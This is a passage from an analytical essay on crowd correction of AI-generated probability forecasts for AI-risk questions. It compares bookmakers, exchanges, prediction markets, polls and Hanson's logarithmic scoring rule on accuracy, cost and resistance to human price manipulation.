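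These results are encouraging for an AI that posts offers, but they don't transfer easily to questions about AI risk. Most people who accept offers on a popular football match are acting on a hunch, whereas the only person to accept the AI's offer on an obscure question about AI-enabled cyberattacks might be a researcher who has just found a relevant vulnerability.

### Markets against prediction polls

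*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on whether trading improves a crowd's forecasts. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events in a two-season tournament. The organisers randomly assigned them to a play-money prediction market or to a prediction poll, where they worked alone or in teams.

The market beat the simple average of the poll's forecasts in both seasons. But the team poll beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then made the combined forecast more extreme. Its advantage was greatest early in long-running questions. This is promising for AI risk, where most questions are long-running and people have to act on forecasts well before the answers are known.

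The last of those adjustments could, however, make forecasts of rare events worse. A common version raises the odds to a power, which pushes a forecast away from 50%. This makes sense if people began at 50% and each found a little evidence in the same direction. In the earlier example, two people who started from 5% averaged 9.5% when the right answer was 17.4%. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 would lower that average to 3.3%, even further from the right answer. For rare events, an operator should instead push the forecast away from the crowd's starting point, which would be the AI's first forecast.

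*Crowd Prediction Systems*, a 2024 follow-up by some of the same researchers, found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between markets and team polls. Under either system, a small group of elite forecasters did better than a larger ordinary crowd, so who made the forecasts mattered more than whether they traded or were polled. Markets with an automated market maker produced more accurate forecasts than those with an order book, particularly on questions with little trading. Most of an AI's questions would attract little trading.

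### How quickly prices absorb news

Researchers measure speed by timing how long a price takes to reach its new level after a clear piece of news, or by comparing two venues to see which one's price moves first.

A goal is almost ideal for the first method because everybody can see exactly when it happened. But play continues afterwards, so a later price change might reflect either the goal or what followed it. Croxson and Reade (2013) avoided this problem by choosing 160 matches with a goal just before half-time, when play stops. If Betfair's price hadn't fully adjusted to the goal by then, it should have kept drifting in the same direction during the break, and bettors could have profited. According to Whelan's summary, the study found no way to profit during half-time, so the price had already adjusted.

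Other studies find slower or less complete adjustment. Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2021) studied how exchange prices respond to the first goal of a match and found larger errors when the goal was a surprise, such as one by a long shot late in the game. According to Whelan, prices move too far when the favourite scores first and not far enough when the long shot does. Both errors leave the favourite's price too high, as if bettors were reluctant to give up their pre-match view.

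In Whelan's own data, returns on long-shot bets get steadily worse late in matches, and even makers lose money on them. Bettors apparently overestimate the chance of a late comeback. So exchange odds can adjust within minutes of a goal and still misjudge how it changes the likely result.

For most questions about AI risk, a delay of minutes is unimportant, but a delay of a day or a week could matter. Some bookmakers lag behind others by roughly that long.

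### Leaders and followers

*New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market* compares two bookmakers on 2,132 matches in the six main European leagues during the 2012–13 season. SBOBet, which serves mostly Asian customers, accepts large bets with little regard for who places them. Ladbrokes, an old British firm with thousands of betting shops, discourages informed bettors. The study recorded both firms' odds at eight points from the day before a match to the last second before kick-off. On average, SBOBet changed its odds in more than five of the seven intervals between those points, and Ladbrokes in fewer than one.

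SBOBet's odds predicted changes in Ladbrokes' odds. When Ladbrokes moved, it closed about half of the gap between its own odds and SBOBet's earlier odds on the favourite. If SBOBet offered 1.90 and Ladbrokes 1.70, for example, Ladbrokes would typically move to about 1.78, slightly less than halfway because of its larger margin. However, Ladbrokes' odds on the day before a match did not improve a forecast of SBOBet's closing odds.

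Since Ladbrokes usually left its odds alone, it closed only about 9% of the gap in an average interval. Over seven intervals, if SBOBet's odds stayed where they were, that adds up to:

1 − (1 − 0.0915)⁷ = 0.49

So by kick-off Ladbrokes would have closed about half of a gap from a day earlier. The study's separate estimate from opening and closing probabilities is 46%.

The effect on accuracy was tiny. Converting the study's measures of fit gives a rough idea of the probability that each firm's odds gave to the result that actually happened, as a geometric average over matches:

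| | One day before | At kick-off |
|---|---|---|
| SBOBet | 37.6% | 37.7% |
| Ladbrokes | 37.5% | 37.6% |

A forecast that gave each of the three possible results an equal chance would score 33.3%. Both firms' odds were about four points better than that, and only about a tenth of a point separated them. SBOBet's odds on the day before a match were about as accurate as Ladbrokes' odds at kick-off, so Ladbrokes was roughly a day behind.

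The study concludes that informed bettors move SBOBet's odds and that their information then spreads to Ladbrokes. This is plausible, but SBOBet might also just react faster to public team news, and its odds would move first in either case. An AI forecaster that reads the news every hour could replace a human crowd that is only faster at reacting to public news, but it couldn't replace bettors who have unpublished information.

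Prices on some prediction markets also move before prices on others. *Price Discovery and Trading in Modern Prediction Markets* (Ng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four platforms during the 2024 presidential election and found that Polymarket led Kalshi, particularly when liquidity and trading were high. Prices differed enough for traders to profit by buying on one platform and selling on another. The platform with the most trading will probably give the fastest forecast, but the leader may change with the subject. Polymarket had far more money on that election than Kalshi, which had been allowed to list election contracts for only a month.

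### Why bookmakers survive

Bookmakers still do a lot of business, even though exchanges are usually a little more accurate and often cheaper, partly because many customers don't compare odds. Ladbrokes spent £107, including bonuses, to acquire each customer in 2012, and could expect to recover it from people who bet for fun. Exchanges also don't always offer winners terms as good as the theory suggests. At that time, Betfair's rules allowed it to take up to 60% of a successful customer's profit.

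Flepp, Nüesch and Franck (2017), in *The Liquidity Advantage of the Quote-Driven Market*, give another explanation. A bookmaker guarantees that customers can bet at its posted odds, up to a limit, and an exchange does not. Flepp and his colleagues compared a bookmaker's odds with an exchange's on more than 17,000 football matches around the world. When liquidity on the exchange was low, the bookmaker offered better odds and its customers earned higher returns.

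Liquidity can be low even on famous events. Whelan shows Betfair's screen for a match between Germany and Italy in March 2025, on which customers had already bet £70,807. Only £135 was available to back Italy at the best odds of 4.3. A bet of that size would have moved the best available odds to 4.2, raising the implied chance of an Italian win from 23.3% to 23.8%. A market on an AI-enabled cyberattack might have no offers.

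### When few people trade

A thin market can stay thin just because it started that way. In Whelan's model, makers who expect a quick match post offers close to the fair odds, which attract takers, so their offers get matched. Makers who expect to wait ask for much better odds, which put takers off. The same people with the same opinions can end up in either a thin market or a thick one. An AI that kept reasonable offers on both sides might move a market from thin to thick, but its operator would have to accept some losses to find out.

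It is also hard to tell what a market is forecasting when few people trade. With the earlier offers of 18 and 22 cents on the cyberattack contract, the forecast is clearly about 20%. If the offers are 8 and 35 cents, the midpoint is 21.5%, but nobody has endorsed that number. The last trade might be a month old. After a major attack, a few attentive people might believe that the chance had doubled, but the recorded price would not change unless one of them traded.

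In the 2024 election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House seats six days before the vote. They attracted less than $250,000 in total, and Kalshi's Brier score was 0.241, barely better than the 0.250 it would have scored by forecasting 50% for every seat. FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192, and Crane and Strumpf calculate that somebody could have made money by using the model to bet against the market. In the presidential race, the market did better than the model.

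The House result comes from one small sample, but an AI forecaster would often face a similar situation. On a question with little trading, a statistical model can be more accurate than the market, and replacing the model's forecast with the market price would then lose information. An operator could limit this loss by letting a correction move the published forecast further when more people, or people with better records, support it. A single small trade would then adjust the AI's forecast without replacing it.

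Almost all of this evidence comes from events that happen often and settle quickly. Football matches end in two hours, and even in the geopolitical tournaments, most questions were about events within the following months. Nobody has compared these designs on a large set of questions that take ten years to settle, or on disasters that have never happened.

| Design | Accuracy | Speed | Liquidity | Conditions |
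|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker that accepts informed bettors | Very slightly better than one that restricts them | SBOBet moves before Ladbrokes | Accepts large bets on major matches | Top European football, 2012–13 |
| Bookmaker that restricts informed bettors | Close to the others, partly through copying | Closes about half of a gap in a day | Always quotes odds, but limits stakes; can beat an exchange on quiet matches | Ladbrokes in 2012–13; Flepp and colleagues on football worldwide |
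| Exchange | Slightly better than bookmakers on busy events, with less bias on long shots in racing | Absorbs a goal by half-time, but makes larger errors after surprises | Depends on other customers | Betfair; football and British horse racing |
| Prediction market with an order book | Level with British bookmakers and ahead of poll models on the 2024 presidency; behind a model on House seats | Polymarket led Kalshi in 2024 | From billions of dollars to almost nothing | Crane and Strumpf; Ng and colleagues; one American election |
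| Prediction market with an automated market maker | Better than an order book, especially on quiet questions | No direct comparison with bookmakers | Always quotes a price, at the operator's expense | *Crowd Prediction Systems*; geopolitical questions |
| Prediction poll | Worse than a market with simple averaging; equal or better with teams and weighting | Strongest early in long questions | Needs no trading partner | Atanasov and colleagues; geopolitical questions and play-money markets |

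## How can people be paid for correcting a first forecast?

In sports betting, people who bet badly pay the people who correct the price. An online essay, *How AI will save prediction markets*, calls these groups gamblers and sharps, and adds a third group, hedgers, who trade to get rid of a risk they already have. An insurer might want to hedge against a billion-dollar cyberattack, but hardly anyone will bet on one for fun. On most questions about AI risk, a sponsor will have to pay for corrections and will need a formula to set the payments.

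### Paying for the improvement

The standard formula comes from the economist Robin Hanson and is easiest to see with a single forecaster. A sponsor promises to pay a fixed fee plus *b* × ln(*r*), where *r* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is an amount of money. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, extends this to a crowd. Anyone may replace the current forecast if they collect the payment due on the new one and cover the payment due on the old one. Someone who moves the probability of the eventual outcome from *p* to *q* therefore receives:

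*b* ln(*q*) − *b* ln(*p*) = *b* ln(*q*/*p*)

If this amount is negative, they pay it. This payment rule is the logarithmic market scoring rule, and *b* sets the liquidity, because a larger *b* means more money is won or lost on the same change.

The rule gives people a reason to be honest. Someone who thinks the chance of a yes is π, and who moves the forecast from *p* to *q*, expects to receive:

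*b* × [π ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − π) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

This is largest when π/*q* = (1 − π)/(1 − *q*), which means *q* = π. The old forecast doesn't appear in this condition, so people do best by entering their true belief, whatever the old forecast was. The operator can open at any probability except 0 and 100%, including one an AI produced.

Take the cyberattack question with *b* = $100, and somebody who moves the AI's 10% to 20%:

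If the attack happens: 100 × ln(0.20/0.10) = $69.31

If it does not: 100 × ln(0.80/0.90) = −$11.78

Expected gain if 20% is right: 0.2 × 69.31 − 0.8 × 11.78 = $4.44

In the original example it took three people to get there:

| Correction | If the attack happens | If it does not | Expected, if 20% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security researcher, 10% to 16% | $47.00 | −$6.90 | $3.88 |
| Insurance analyst, 16% to 23% | $36.29 | −$8.70 | $0.30 |
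| Third person, 23% to 20% | −$13.98 | $3.82 | $0.26 |

The expected gains add up to the same $4.44. The analyst moved the forecast too far but can still expect a small profit, because 23% is closer to 20% than 16% was.

To move the price from 10 to 20 cents, a trader buys about 81 contracts for $11.78, or 14.5 cents each. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, points out that the rule works as a market maker when many people trade and as a simple scoring rule when few do. The rule therefore suits a question on which only one expert has anything to add.

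People can also correct only the part of a forecast they know about. Suppose the AI's 10% is a 20% chance of a billion-dollar attack multiplied by a 50% chance that, if one happens, somebody documents both the loss and the AI's role. The insurance analyst can bet on documentation given an attack, raising the 50% to 80% and the overall forecast to 16%. If there is no attack, the bet is cancelled. Hanson proves that with the logarithmic rule such a bet doesn't change the 20%, and that other scoring rules don't guarantee this.

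### What the sponsor pays

Each person settles with the one before, so everything in between cancels and the sponsor's bill depends only on the first and last forecasts. The bill is largest when the crowd ends up certain of the right answer. With *b* = $100:

| Opening forecast | Largest loss if the attack happens | Largest loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $69 | $69 |
| 10% | $230 | $11 |
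| 1% | $461 | $1 |

Opening at the AI's 10% instead of 50% raises the largest possible loss but usually lowers the average one. Hanson shows that sponsors minimise their expected cost by opening at their own belief. If 10% is right and the crowd eventually becomes certain, opening there costs $32.51 on average, compared with $69.31 for opening at 50%. Opening at 10% costs less on average unless the true chance is above about 27%. For a thousand such questions, a sponsor could expect to pay at most about $32,500. But the loss would approach $230,000 if all thousand events happened, and AI disasters might well happen together.

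A small *b* limits the possible loss but makes the forecast move more with each trade. At *b* = $100, a purchase of 40 contracts moves a 20% forecast to 27%. At *b* = $1,000, the same purchase moves it only to 20.6%, but the possible loss is ten times as large. Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2010) add in *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* that if people keep disagreeing, the price never settles because each trade moves it.

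Much of the sponsor's money can also go to people who contribute little. Suppose the forecast stands at 20% when an insurer confirms a $1.2 billion loss that settles the question. Whoever reads the news first and moves the forecast to 99% collects $160, more than twice the $69 that went to the people who had raised it beforehand. A post titled *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests reducing *b* once key information becomes public, since the sponsor can then get that information for free. An AI that reads the news could also move the forecast on the sponsor's account, saving the sponsor the $160.

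The same post points out that the sponsor pays for information that everyone else can use. No single insurer or AI company has much reason to fund forecasts that its competitors can read, so the money would probably have to come from governments or foundations.

### A better forecast leaves less to earn

Suppose that the AI's 10% should have been 12%. Correcting it is worth:

0.12 × 18.23 − 0.88 × 2.25 = $0.21

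The error is a fifth as large as before, but the reward for correcting it is about a twentieth as large, because the expected gain shrinks roughly with the square of the error. To offer $50 for finding this error, a sponsor would have to set *b* to about $24,000 and could lose $55,000 on one question.

The checker also doesn't know whether there is an error to find. Suppose checking a forecast takes $20 worth of time, and one in twenty of the AI's 10% forecasts should have been 20% while the rest are right. At *b* = $100, the average reward for a check is 22 cents. The sponsor would have to raise *b* to about $9,000 before checking paid for itself. If the AI improves so that only one forecast in a hundred is wrong, *b* has to rise to $45,000. This is the problem Grossman and Stiglitz identified.

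Correcting a small error may not be worth $20 to anyone, in which case it is reasonable to leave the error in place. Large, rare errors are more worrying. Correcting a forecast from 10% to 60% is worth $75, but if only one forecast in a hundred is that wrong, a random check earns an average of 75 cents. People don't choose forecasts to check at random, though, and a security researcher who already knows about a new attack method can correct the forecast in a minute. For errors that no one knows about, the sponsor would probably do better to pay people a flat fee to examine a random sample of the AI's forecasts.

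The scoring rule also matters for rare events. An operator could instead pay $444 per unit of improvement in the Brier score, so that moving 10% to 20% is again worth $4.44 if 20% is right. Correcting 1% to 2% would then be worth 4 cents, compared with 39 cents under the logarithmic rule with *b* = $100. Even 39 cents is a small payment for discovering that a disaster is twice as likely as the AI thought.

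### When it pays to wait

So far, we have assumed that each person trades only once. Someone who can trade repeatedly may earn more by waiting before they trade, depending on how their evidence combines with other people's.

The two forecasters who start from 5% have each found an independent fact that doubles the odds. If both trade honestly and 17.4% is right, whoever trades first can expect to make $7.18 and the other only $2.96, so both have a reason to hurry.

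Suppose that an attack will happen if and only if hackers have found a certain flaw and a bank has failed to fix it. One person knows whether the first condition holds, and another knows whether the second does. Everyone else gives each condition an independent 50% chance, so the forecast opens at 25%. If both people trade honestly, whoever goes first earns $21.58 on average and the other earns $34.66, so both would rather wait until the other's information is public.

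In *Gaming prediction markets* (2010), Yiling Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for the logarithmic rule. Honest trading is the only equilibrium when people hold separate clues to the same outcome that are independent once the outcome is given. It is not an equilibrium when their pieces of evidence are simply independent of each other, like the flaw and the fix. Traders may then hold back or, if it doesn't cost too much, bluff by pushing the price the wrong way and later profiting from those they misled. Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the payments over time to discourage delay. On a question that runs until 2028, though, this would also shrink the reward for responding to something that happens in 2027.

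Michael Ostrovsky studied markets with strategic traders in 2012. He showed that for a broad class of contracts, the price by the end of trading reaches what the traders would believe if they pooled all their information. One exception is a contract that pays if exactly one of two coins came up heads, when each of two traders has seen one coin. Each thinks the chance is 50%, so neither trades, though together they know the answer. Even where Ostrovsky's result applies, it is only moderately reassuring for forecasts of AI risk, because a company deciding how much to spend on security in 2026 gains little from a price that becomes accurate in December 2027.

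### A dealer that learns from its orders

The logarithmic rule moves the price by the same formula whoever is trading. A dealer can instead infer from an order what the customer might know, and charge for the risk that the customer knows more than the dealer does. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed that this risk alone creates a gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices, even if the dealer makes no profit.

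A simple version appears in *Generalized second law of thermodynamics in the Glosten-Milgrom model* (2022). Suppose that a fifth of traders know the outcome and the rest buy or sell at random. If the attack is going to happen, the next order is a purchase with probability 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. If it isn't, the probability is 0.4. A dealer who starts from the AI's 10% and receives an order to buy should update to:

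(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 14.3%

So the dealer asks 14.3 cents for a contract and, by the same reasoning, offers 6.9 cents to anyone selling one. Two purchases in a row would raise the forecast to 20%.

At these prices the dealer breaks even. On average, 40 of every hundred traders are uninformed buyers who each overpay by 4.3 cents, so the dealer gains $1.71 from them. Another two are informed buyers whose contracts will pay $1. They each gain 85.7 cents, so the dealer loses $1.71 to them.

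This works much less well if most of the customers are experts. If 80% of traders know the outcome, the dealer has to pay sellers only 1.2 cents and charge buyers 50 cents. A researcher who thinks the probability is 20% won't trade at either price, so the forecast doesn't change. Obscure questions about AI are likely to have this problem, so they need a subsidy.

Das's *A Learning Market-Maker in the Glosten-Milgrom Model* extends the model to a true value that changes over time and informed traders who are only partly right. After a long run of balanced buy and sell orders, this kind of dealer can become overconfident in its price. When big news then arrives, it treats each new order as weak evidence and adjusts the price far too slowly.

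Brahma and colleagues fixed this with a Bayesian market maker that can raise its uncertainty after each trade. It calculates how likely the recent orders were under its current uncertainty and under twice that uncertainty. If the orders were more likely under the doubled value, it adopts that value, and the next orders move the price further.

Simulations compared the Bayesian market maker with the logarithmic rule, with 1,000 runs for each of two kinds of news. When the true value changed by moderate amounts, the Bayesian market maker earned 2,081 units of play currency on average, while the logarithmic rule lost 2,457. The Bayesian market maker's price was also typically about 3 points from the true value on a 100-point scale, compared with 5 for the logarithmic rule. When the true value could jump anywhere, the Bayesian market maker still made a profit on average, but its possible losses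 have no limit, and its worst loss was 50,184, six times the worst under the logarithmic rule.

Students then traded with both market makers at the same time, in two matching markets on how often a randomly moving ball would hit one edge of a grid before the opposite one. The Bayesian market maker made more money in five of six experiments, though in one of them about 30,000 of its 47,232 units of profit came from one student who would buy at any price. Its price was closer to the truth over the whole trading period in four experiments. The Bayesian market maker did badly in the only stable market whose true value was below the opening price of 50. Students had to sell contracts to bring the price down, and both market makers stayed far too high for most of the session. Six experiments with at most 17 students each can't establish much, but the same failure would matter in a market on AI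 disasters if an AI set the opening price too high.

An operator who wants information doesn't need to break even. Das and Magdon-Ismail found in *Adapting to a Market Shock* that when uncertainty is extreme, a monopoly dealer can offer more liquidity than competing dealers would, because it accepts early losses to learn the new value and earns them back later. A public forecaster could accept the early losses without trying to recover them.

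### An AI that takes the other side

An AI could also give the first forecast by posting offers on an existing exchange. Suppose it offers to buy 100 cyberattack contracts at 8 cents and to sell 100 at 12. If the true chance is 10%, it earns an average of 2 cents per contract from people who trade on a hunch. Then an analyst learns of an unpublished loss that raises the chance to 95%, and buys all 100 contracts at 12 cents. The AI can expect to lose $83, as much as it would earn on 4,150 contracts traded on hunches. It would also compete with professionals. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*, reports that Kalshi recruits trading firms and hedge funds as market makers.

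Exchanges also reward correctors less precisely. If plenty of contracts are for sale at 10 cents and the true chance is 12%, someone who wrongly believes it is 20% makes an average of 2 cents on each contract, although the AI's forecast of 10% was better. Under the logarithmic rule with *b* = $100, that person would move the forecast to 20% and lose $2.05 on average. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected profit from moving an automated market maker's price to one's own forecast equals the gain in score. In an order book, profit also depends on how far the forecaster disagrees with the price and how much the price moves during the purchase. Accurate forecasters can lose money there if they bet the wrong amounts. As a remedy, the paper proposes setting the size of each bet by a formula derived from a scoring rule, with larger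 bets for larger disagreements.

Prophet, a 2026 venue, gives an AI the bookmaker's whole job of pricing the bets and taking the other side. Its $10,000 trial can show very little about whether this works. If the AI took 100 independent even-money bets of $100 each with a 5% margin, its expected profit would be $500, but the standard deviation from luck would be about $1,000, so it would lose money in roughly three such trials out of ten. It would need about 1,600 bets for the expected profit to be two standard deviations above zero. If the 100 bets were instead on long shots with a 10% chance of winning, the standard deviation would be about $3,000.

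In an even smaller pilot, Gu and colleagues gave an AI trader $200 to use on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It finished with $360.67, a return of 80%, but a few bets made a large difference: without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. Even a clear profit for Prophet wouldn't prove that its AI forecasts well, because a dealer can also make money from customers who forecast badly.

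On Delphi, a venue run by the company Gensyn, a formula sets the prices and AI agents forecast by trading against it. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* acknowledges that without trades, the opening price "is just a number". In Prophet's design, the opening price contains the AI's judgment even before anyone trades.

### Scoring people against the AI

A tournament can pay for corrections without any trading. The operator records the AI's forecast, collects forecasts from people and, once the question resolves, pays each person according to how much better their score was than the AI's. Subtracting the AI's score doesn't change people's incentive to forecast honestly, since participants can't change that score.

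However, people have to bear their losses, or they can profit from forecasts they don't believe. Suppose the operator pays $100 times the improvement in Brier score and charges nothing for doing worse than the AI. A person who agrees with the AI's 10% could enter 100%, collect $81 if the attack happens and lose nothing if it doesn't. At a 10% chance, that is worth $8.10 on average.

*A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems* (Abernethy and Frongillo, 2011) avoids this by requiring participants to deposit enough to cover any loss, and suggests vouchers for people who don't want to risk their own money. Its mechanism generalises Hanson's. The operator publishes a first hypothesis, which can be a whole statistical model, and people bet on changes to it. Each person's profit is the amount by which their change reduces the error on data revealed later. Someone who thinks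 an AI underestimates cyberattacks in general could then correct fifty forecasts with one adjustment. If the crowd makes the hypothesis worse, the operator collects money, which is a kind of insurance against bad corrections.

They contrast this with the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in predicting film ratings. A 9.9% improvement would have earned nothing, and competitors had good reason to hide their methods from each other.

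Copying is the main weakness of scoring everyone against the same first forecast. If one person publicly moves 10% to 20% and nine others then enter 20% as well, the sponsor pays ten times for one discovery. To prevent this, the operator could score each person against the forecast just before theirs, which amounts to using Hanson's rule, or keep forecasts sealed until everyone has entered one. With sealed forecasts, the sponsor would still pay ten times if ten people found the same fact, but would learn that they had found it independently. Under Hanson's rule, only the first of them would earn anything, and the other nine would have no reason to report that they agreed.

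## How easily can each design be manipulated?

Paying for accuracy only motivates people who want the money. An AI developer that wants headlines to report a low estimate of AI risk may care much more about lowering the published number than about losing a few hundred dollars to do it.

People can interfere with a question like the one about a billion-dollar cyberattack in four ways, not all of which make the forecast worse. One is pushing the price, which means trading to move the forecast away from an honest estimate. This makes the forecast worse for as long as the push lasts.

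Trading on confidential information usually improves the forecast. If hackers have just taken $1.2 billion from a bank, an employee could buy yes contracts before the bank announces the theft. This moves the price closer to the truth, but whoever sold the contracts loses money, and the bank may be harmed too.

Traders can also change the event itself. With *b* = $100 and an opening forecast of 10%, a hacker could make at most $230 by betting on an attack and then carrying it out, which is hardly a reason to attempt a billion-dollar theft. A more realistic worry is a manager at an AI company who bets on a model's release date and then decides whether to release it on Friday or Monday. The forecast may then look accurate only because the bet changed what happened.

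Finally, traders can try to influence the resolution. Under rules like those of RAND's question, someone holding yes contracts could profit by persuading a journalist to call an attack "AI-enabled". The price might then correctly predict the official decision but mislead anyone who wanted to know about attacks. Confusion about the rules can also distort prices, without any cheating. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes election night in 2000 on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa. When television networks projected that George W. Bush had won the Electoral College, the price of the Bush contract rose to nearly $1, even though the contract paid out on the popular vote, which Bush was losing.

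### Do pushed prices stay pushed?

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, tested manipulation at racetracks, where winners share the pool and the odds reflect how much people have bet on each horse. Camerer placed bets of $500 or $1,000, compared the horses with similar ones, and then cancelled the bets, so the test cost nothing. The bets visibly moved the odds. Other bettors were slightly more inclined to back the same horses, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Camerer (1996), a working paper with the same title, had concluded that nobody could successfully manipulate these markets. The 1998 version is more cautious and suggests that some bettors treated the bets as information and others did not.

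Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran a laboratory test of price manipulation in 2006. Traders received private clues about whether an asset would be worth 0, 40 or 100, and in some sessions half of them earned a bonus if the price was high. Prices were no less accurate in those sessions, because the other traders allowed for the bias when they decided which offers to accept. Traders can make this adjustment more easily when they can guess whether the manipulators want to raise or lower the price.

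Rhode and Strumpf's evidence comes from real elections. One of them made 11 trades on the Iowa exchange during the 2000 presidential campaign, choosing the side at random and trading in the evening, when few people were watching. The trades came to $3,116, about 2% of all the money traded. Prices jumped at first, but other traders undid half of the effect within two hours and all of it within twelve. The exchange also had a second market on the same election, and when the experimenter traded in only one of them, prices in the other barely moved, so traders apparently didn't take the trades as news.

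A larger attack came in October 2004 on TradeSports, then the leading exchange for bets on the presidential election. A single investor's sales drove the implied chance of Bush's re-election from 54% to 10% in three minutes, and the price recovered within minutes. Nobody knows the investor's motive, but Rhode and Strumpf point out that the attack would have been a cheap way to get publicity. It cost about $20,000 and drew wide press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal would have cost $200,000.

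In the most informative experiment, however, the effect of manipulation was still present after 60 days. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) traded in 817 markets on Manifold, a platform with an automated market maker and a currency that users could give to charity at the time but not cash in. They randomly chose whether to push each price up five points, push it down five points or leave it alone. This created a 10-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down, which shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days.

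This conflicts with the Iowa result less than it seems to. The Iowa exchange had about a thousand active traders following one famous election, while the average market in Rasooly and Rozzi's sample had 27. Eleven trades are also too few to detect a small lasting effect. Rhode and Strumpf found a similar pattern in New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944. When newspapers accused someone of manipulating the odds on a presidential race, the odds soon returned to about where they had been. When Rhode and Strumpf also included state and city races, which attracted much less money, odds that had moved in the Democrats' favour were still somewhat high five days later.

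Most questions about AI risk would be more like Manifold's than like questions about a presidential election. Many of the 817 markets were about AI. Long-term questions may be even easier to manipulate, but Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would resolve after 2025.

In their model, a push can last because traders who see a higher price may conclude that somebody knows something, and raise their own estimates. In simulations where traders based their beliefs entirely on the price, they never undid the push at all. Traders with another source of estimates should be harder to mislead, and this seems to be true. When Metaculus had the same question, 47% of the gap disappeared within a week, compared with 23% for other questions, although the difference was only weakly significant. An operator could give traders another source by keeping the AI's own forecast visible beside the corrected one.

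### When manipulators attract correctors

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that manipulators can improve a forecast. In their model, informed traders profit from people who trade for other reasons, including manipulators, and the prospect of that profit leads more people to become informed. The other traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants, but they allow for the average target, so that average doesn't affect the price. Greater uncertainty about the target makes good information more profitable, which can make the price more accurate.

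*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that manipulation makes the price worse if nobody else changes what they do. Manipulation can improve the price only if other people respond to it, and whether they respond depends on how much they can earn by doing so.

Suppose that the cyberattack forecast stands at 10%, that 10% is right, and that *b* = $100. Under the payment formula for an automated market maker, a manipulator can expect the following results:

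| Push from 10% | If the attack happens | If it does not | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 5% | −$69.31 | $5.41 | −$2.07 |
| Down to 2% | −$160.94 | $8.52 | −$8.43 |
| Up to 20% | $69.31 | −$11.78 | −$3.67 |
| Up to 40% | $138.63 | −$40.55 | −$22.63 |

Halving the forecast probability of a rare disaster costs a manipulator about $2 on average, which is trivial if a government uses the forecast to decide how much to spend on security. The manipulator makes a profit nine times out of ten. Doubling the forecast costs somewhat more, and the manipulator usually loses money.

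Whoever moves the forecast back to 10% can expect to gain the same $2.07. For that gain to cover $20 worth of checking, the sponsor would have to raise *b* to about $970, even if the trader knew for certain that someone had pushed the price. A larger *b* also makes the push more expensive, but not by enough to deter a company. At *b* = $10,000, halving the forecast would cost $207 on average, while the sponsor could lose $23,000 on that one question.

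A manipulator who keeps pushing the forecast is easier to deal with. If correctors restore the forecast every day and the manipulator pushes it back down to 5% every day, the manipulator loses an average of about $750 over a year, which the correctors can expect to collect. Once correctors know that another push is coming tomorrow, they have a financial reason to watch the question. Hanson and Oprea's argument is therefore much weaker against someone who pushes only once, perhaps the day before a vote on AI regulation.

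Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment tests the argument in markets where traders could earn very little by correcting the price. They traded only where moving the price five points cost $2 or less. On a question with an even chance, someone who undid a $2 push could expect to gain about 10 cents for charity. Within a week, 17% of the gap disappeared in markets with fewer traders than the median, compared with 33% in the others. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, still only 37% disappeared.

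They then repeated the test in 110 Manifold markets whose currency could be converted into dollars. Each push moved the price by four points and cost $15.72 on average. Prices seemed to recover faster in these markets, but the markets were also more active. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, prices recovered 43% of the push when the currency was convertible and 51% when it was not. A convertible currency therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a thinly traded market correct a manipulated price.

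### How each design protects itself

Bookmakers are probably the hardest to manipulate, because they can limit accounts and ignore bets from customers whose judgment they don't trust. A stranger who bets heavily on the wrong side mostly gives the bookmaker a chance to make money. A public forecaster that copied this policy would also ignore an unknown security researcher who was right.

An exchange relies on other traders to reverse a manipulated price, and on surveillance to catch the manipulator. Manipulators are easier to catch when records identify each account. Rhode and Strumpf had records of every TradeSports transaction in the weeks around the attacks but couldn't see who made them. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) had an identifier for every account on Intrade, another exchange, and could follow individual traders through an apparent manipulation attempt during the 2012 presidential election.

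The operator of an exchange or an automated market maker can also publish the average price over the past week. Even if the 44-point fall on TradeSports had lasted an hour, it would have lowered a weekly average by only about a quarter of a point. But averaging doesn't help against manipulation that lasts two months, and it makes the forecast slower to reflect real news.

High trading volume can give false reassurance, because traders can fake it. In wash trading, one person or a group of people working together takes both sides of a bet. Rhode and Strumpf found 46 newspaper accusations of foul play in New York's election betting, of which 27 concerned wash bets or bluffs (offers that bettors withdrew as soon as somebody accepted them). The wash bets and bluffs had little or no effect on the odds.

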